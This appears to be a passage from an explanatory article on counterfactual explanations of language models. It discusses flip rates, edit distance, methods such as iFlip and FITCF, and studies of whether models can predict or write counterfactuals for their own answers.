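One example shows how a strong model can fail at this task. It uses a problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Grace weighs 125 pounds, and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. Alex weighs 498 pounds, and together they weigh 623. The edited version adds a note that the dataset lists Alex's weight as 497 pounds, which would make the total 622.

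| Model | Answered 622 to the edited version | Most common answer changed? | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 10 runs | yes | no change |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 10 runs | yes | no change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 runs | no | no change |

All three models detected that the note contradicted the problem and predicted that they would ignore it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then usually followed it. The note could be a correction, so 622 may not be a wrong answer, but these two models' predictions were wrong either way. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly predicted its most common answer, though a single run of the edited prompt would have had about a 30% chance of showing a flip.

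One coding problem asks for the largest number in a list. On the original prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 used an explicit loop in two of five runs. The edit told it to create variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", which resemble Python's words for loops. The model predicted that these names would make no difference, but it then used a loop in all five runs. This flip is less striking than the one on GSM8K because the model's mixed results on the original prompt already put it close to the boundary.

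Zeng and colleagues ran each prompt only once for the 18-model ranking. They requested a temperature of zero, but some providers require a temperature of 1 for models that reason before answering. Some of the recorded flips are therefore probably sampling noise, which no model could predict.

Training can improve these predictions. Zeng and colleagues had another model write edits meant to flip or preserve the target model's answer, then ran the target to check whether the edits worked. The editing model often misplaced the target's boundary and had to revise its edits. The researchers also kept roughly equal numbers of flips and non-flips, so that always guessing the same outcome would earn little reward. Reinforcement learning on these and related tasks raised the average skill of all three models they trained.

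In some comparisons, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's flips better than a trained Llama model did, so the improvement does not show that the models had learned to observe their own workings. But Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-knowledge. A model's own explanations removed 2 to 4 percentage points more of the observers' errors than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The two results are compatible because an explanation can contain information about a model that the model doesn't use when it predicts its own flips.

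## Why a high flip rate does not make a good counterfactual

Besides flipping the answer, a good counterfactual should make a small change, read as a normal question about a possible situation, change something that bears on the reason for the answer, and give the reader new information. An edit can flip the answer and still fail any of these requirements.

Suppose a model answers no to "Can a 15-year-old American vote in a presidential election?" and yes to all seven of these invented edits:

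| Edited question | Edit distance | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Can an 18-year-old American vote in a presidential election? | 0.22 | none |
| Can a 45-year-old American vote in a presidential election? | 0.11 | goes far past the boundary |
| Is Paris the capital of France? | 1.00 | replaces the question |
| Can a 15-year-old American vote yes in a presidential yes election? | 0.18 | garbled |
| Can a 15-year-old American born 40 years ago vote in a presidential election? | 0.31 | impossible |
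| Can a 15-year-old American watch a presidential election? | 0.22 | leaves the reason, age, untouched |
| Can a 15-year-old American vote in a presidential election if the law allows it? | 0.36 | tells the reader nothing |

The flip rate is 100%, but only the first edit, from 15 to 18, is a good counterfactual. It shows that the model's answer changes somewhere between those ages, while the second edit shows only that it changes between 15 and 45. Word-level edit distance wrongly treats the second edit as smaller, because changing "15-year-old" to "18-year-old" also requires changing "a" to "an".

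Researchers measure some of these qualities separately. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, measure fluency as a ratio that compares how well a language model predicts the edited text with how well it predicts the original. A ratio of 1 means the two are equally predictable. This is safer than reporting the perplexity of the edited text alone, which can fall just because an editor has rewritten the original in smoother prose.

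*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) examines edits meant to reverse one opinion in a sentence. If a review praises the food and criticizes the service, an edit that reverses the opinion of the food should leave the criticism of the service unchanged. The paper counts an edit as valid only if it reverses the intended opinion and preserves the other. It also measures how often an edit contradicts itself, such as by calling the same thing "poor and smooth".

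To check whether an edit bears on the reason for an answer, Kalyvas and colleagues use words that people have marked as evidence:

precision = changes inside the marked evidence / all changes

If an edit makes four changes and three fall on words that people marked as reasons for the label, its precision is 0.75. But the model may rely on other words. If changing only an actor's name, which nobody marked, flips the label of a film review, the precision is 0, yet the edit may have exposed a shortcut in the model. Low precision is therefore a fault in an edit meant to test the task, but not necessarily in one meant to explain the model.

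The reason for an answer also depends on which alternative it is compared with. Ross and colleagues give the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", whose answer is the drawer. Deleting "not" changes the answer to the bed, while replacing "clean" with "dirty" changes it to the laundry hamper. Either edit counts as a success in a plain flip rate. *Macro* (2026), a paper on generating counterfactuals in several languages, reports one English test in which 57% of edits changed the model's label but only 38% changed it to the requested one.

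### How generators pursue flips

Some generators keep editing until the label changes. *iFlip*, first released in January 2026, does this with a classifier and a language model:

1. The classifier labels the original text, and the researchers choose a different label as the target.
2. The language model receives the text and both labels, and writes an edited version.
3. The classifier labels the edited version. If it gives the target label, the process stops.
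4. Otherwise, the language model receives its failed edit with feedback and revises it. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, or a criticism that the language model writes of its own edit.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the classifier gives the target label or the rounds run out.

The loop checks only the label, so an edit that changes far more than necessary can pass.

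*iFlip* reports a flip rate 57.8% higher on average than five earlier methods, with similarity to the original 8.3% lower. The gain is relative, so a rate of 0.50 would become 0.79. The individual results imply a larger gain, since they average about 0.78 for iFlip with verbal criticism and 0.40 for the earlier methods. The table shows the results for news articles, with Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and BERT as the classifier:

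| Method | Label flip rate | Embedding similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE (one direct request) | 0.42 | 0.71 | 57 |
| CGG (one request listing important words) | 0.53 | 0.69 | 122 |
| Causal What-Ifs (repeated self-review) | 0.64 | 0.46 | 44 |
| iFlip with confidence | 0.89 | 0.47 | 44 |
| iFlip with verbal criticism | 0.90 | 0.53 | 64 |

iFlip with verbal criticism beats Causal What-Ifs on both flips and similarity, so its gain doesn't come only from larger edits. Compared with FIZLE, however, it more than doubles the flip rate at a considerable cost in similarity. The cost depends on the task. On film reviews, the same version of iFlip raised the flip rate from FIZLE's 0.92 to nearly 1.00 while similarity rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.90. Fluency was mixed too, with perplexity on news lower than CGG's but higher than FIZLE's.

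Most of the gain over FIZLE seems to come from trying again and stopping at the first success. With the smaller editor, OLMo 2 7B, FIZLE's flip rate averaged 0.40 over four tests. Repeated attempts with no feedback reached 0.75, and adding verbal criticism raised this only to 0.78. When the feedback was a list of randomly chosen words, the rate was 0.80. Lists of the words that mattered most to the classifier gave 0.75 to 0.79, depending on how the researchers identified them. A high flip rate from this method is therefore weak evidence that the edits changed what the classifier based its label on.

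In the user study, three people rated edits of ten news articles on a six-point scale:

| Method | Explains the decision | Shows how to reach another outcome | Realistic and practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2.80 |
| FIZLE | 3.27 | 2.93 | 3.40 |
| iFlip with verbal criticism | 5.10 | 5.13 | 4.83 |

The differences are large and the raters mostly agreed, but the sample is small. None of the three questions was about whether a smaller edit would have worked, so a thorough rewrite could score well. The study also didn't test whether the edits helped people predict the classifier's labels.

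A training experiment in the same paper is better evidence that flip rate and usefulness can diverge. The paper trained a classifier on film reviews, with or without iFlip's edits, and tested it on counterfactual reviews written by people. Without the edits, its accuracy was 50%.

| Feedback used to make the edits | Label flip rate of the edits | Accuracy after training on them |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.964 | 71% |
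| Important words (four versions) | 0.968 to 0.978 | 90% to 91% |
| Verbal criticism | 0.984 | 72% |

The edits with the highest flip rate were among the least useful for training. Edits written by people raised accuracy to 91%, about the same as the important-word versions.

### Using flips as a filter

*FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) uses label flips to choose examples for a prompt. The method identifies the words that most influenced a BERT classifier and gives them to a language model, which edits a varied sample of texts. BERT then labels the edited texts, and the method discards any whose label has not changed. The remaining pairs of original and edited texts serve as examples in the prompt when the language model edits a new text.

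The filter helped, but usually not much. The table shows results for news articles edited by Qwen2.5 72B, using four ways of identifying important words. Edit distance here is the number of word changes divided by the length of the original.

| Important words from | Flips with filter | Flips without filter | Distance with filter | Distance without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 77% | 34% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
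| Integrated Gradients | 42% | 40.5% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| LIME | 45% | 42.5% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| SHAP | 39% | 34% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The filter appears to raise the Gradient version's flip rate by 43 points, but it also makes the edits three times as large. On average, they contain almost as many word changes as the original article had words. This version's flip rate is well above LIME's 45%, but LIME's edits are about a third of the size. Removing half of the examples from the prompt had a larger effect than removing the filter, and cut the flip rate to between 14% and 18% for all four versions.

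The smallest model in the study, Llama 3 8B, did best on news, with flip rates of 94% to 96% and edit distances of about 0.2. In these tests, each model labelled its own edits. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 72B flipped less often because it was better at recognizing the underlying context. If so, the smaller model's high rate partly reflects how easily a few new words changed its labels.

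### When models write counterfactuals for their own answers

A model can also write a counterfactual to explain its own answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Each model answered a question, revised the question to change its answer to a given target, and then answered the revised question. A revision counted as valid only if the model gave the target answer.

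A problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, shows how an edit can change the answer without producing the intended one. Someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the weight with gummy worms. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to that version is 22, and the model answered 26. Changing the first weight to 3.5 pounds would have made 25 correct, with an edit of the same size.

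By label flip rate, this revision would be a success because the answer changed from 16 to 26. On GSM8K, most of the models reached the target in fewer than 10% of cases. Their flip rates would probably have been much higher, since changing almost any number in such a problem changes the answer.

Validity also depends on whether the earlier conversation is still in the model's context. Llama 3.3 70B gave the target answer for 67% of its revised income descriptions when they were tested in a new conversation, and for 99% when its original answer and the request for a revision were still in context. On a set of yes/no decisions, however, keeping the earlier conversation lowered validity from 90% to 77%. Since the earlier messages influence the answer in both cases, researchers should test edited questions in a new conversation.

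#### Measuring the overshoot

These tests don't show how much smaller a successful edit could have been. Mayne and colleagues could measure this because they had each model's prediction for every possible input. Besides the income data described earlier, they used 1,600 combinations of house features and 1,936 combinations of patient features. They measured the distance between two inputs with a version of Gower's distance:

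d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Here p is the number of features, and each feature's difference is a fraction of that feature's full range. If an edit flips the prediction, its excess distance is its distance from the original minus the distance from the original to the nearest input that also flips the prediction.

In an invented example, a model predicts a price below $1.5 million for a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors. The nearest input with a higher prediction is the same house with 4,000 square feet. Area ranges from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so that edit has a distance of (1,000/9,500)/4, or about 0.03. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.64 and the excess is about 0.62.

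Seven models wrote a counterfactual for every input, first without any instruction about size and then with an instruction to make the smallest change that would work. These are the averages across models:

| Data | Valid, no instruction | Excess distance | Valid, told to be minimal | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
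| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

The trade-off described earlier for income was at least as strong for houses and patients. The models found the smallest edit that flipped the label for only 3% of inputs without the instruction and 15% with it. No model did well on both validity and size, and the pattern persisted with three other measures of distance and 20 wordings of each request.

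The small excess distances in the last column need careful interpretation because they cover only edits that flipped the prediction. A model that makes tiny changes everywhere succeeds mainly on inputs already close to the boundary, where the excess can hardly be large. The two excess-distance columns therefore do not cover the same inputs.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the models' failures. An unstable boundary explains little, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed income edits also failed under all 50 wordings of the prediction prompt. Difficulty applying the distance formula may explain some failures by non-reasoning models, which picked the nearest of four houses 58% to 72% of the time. But reasoning models picked it 98% to 100% of the time and still failed at the main task. In 30 written chains of reasoning, one of these models, DeepSeek-R1 70B, never explicitly tried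 to predict its own answer to an edited input. Instructing it to do so raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance also rose slightly.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does not reward models for learning to predict how they would answer in a separate conversation. Specific training can help with part of this problem. *Would this change your answer?* later trained two models on the measured effects of prompt edits, and both became substantially better at predicting the effect of a hint planted in a prompt. But predicting the effect of a given edit is easier than finding the smallest edit that changes the answer.

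It is unclear whether larger models write better counterfactuals for themselves. Kalyvas and colleagues found that each doubling in model size was associated with a flip rate about 12 percentage points higher on sentiment and natural language inference. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that smaller models tended to reach the target more often, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship with general ability. The studies used different tasks and prompts, so their findings may not generalize.

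### Reporting flips and size together

A flip at distance d shows that the boundary lies within d of the original question, at least in that direction. The smaller d is, the more precisely the flip locates the boundary. A short edit that doesn't flip the label rules out a boundary at that point, but it can't serve as a counterfactual.

The flip rate can't distinguish between generators that flip every label, even if some make larger edits than others. Ross and colleagues tested four versions of their method for finding small edits. The method masks different shares of a text, has a language model fill the gaps, and searches for the smallest share that flips the label. On film reviews, all four versions flipped 100% of the labels, but the average edit ranged from 17% to 30% of the words.

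One way to report both properties is to count only flips within a distance limit t:

F(t) = (1/N) Σ 1[M(xᵢ) ≠ M(x̃ᵢ) and d(xᵢ, x̃ᵢ) ≤ t]

Failed edits stay in the total, so a generator can't improve its score by succeeding only on easy questions. Here are two invented generators:

| Largest edit distance allowed | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
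| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| no limit | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Generator A has a much higher label flip rate, but B is better for finding the boundary. Researchers should choose the limit before seeing the results, or report the rate at several limits. They should also compare generators on the same texts.

Excess distance is more direct, but nobody can test every possible wording of a question to find the smallest edit that flips the answer. A substitute is to compare each edit with the smallest flipping edit that any method has found for the same question. This underestimates the true excess if a smaller edit exists. A simpler check is to undo each change in turn and run the model again. If the answer stays flipped without one of the changes, the edit was larger than it needed to be. Passing this check doesn't prove an edit is the smallest possible, since a different edit might be smaller.

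### Why researchers still need flip rates

An edit that doesn't flip the answer is not a counterfactual for that model, however small and fluent it is. This is usually a more serious fault than making a larger edit than necessary. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, and a clinician reads its explanation that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. If the model would still predict a high risk at 110, the clinician has a false picture of it and may choose a treatment because of that. If it would already have predicted a low risk at 125, the explanation is imprecise but true.

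Flips also take little work to check. Testing an edit takes one more run of the model, or a few if its answers vary, and other researchers with the same model and settings can repeat the test. Human ratings take far more work. In the *iFlip* user study, each participant spent about half an hour on ten articles. Automatic measures can also be slow. Ross and colleagues found that measuring the fluency of an edited film review took about 16.5 seconds, slightly longer than writing the edit.

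These advantages make flips useful for filtering edits, even where they are a poor measure of quality. A researcher can discard edits that do not flip the answer, then compare the rest on size, fluency, whether their content is possible, and usefulness to a reader. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* measures most qualities only on the edits that pass its filters, but separately reports the share of all generated edits that passed. Without that share, a generator that produces two excellent edits in a hundred attempts would look better than one that produces eighty good ones.
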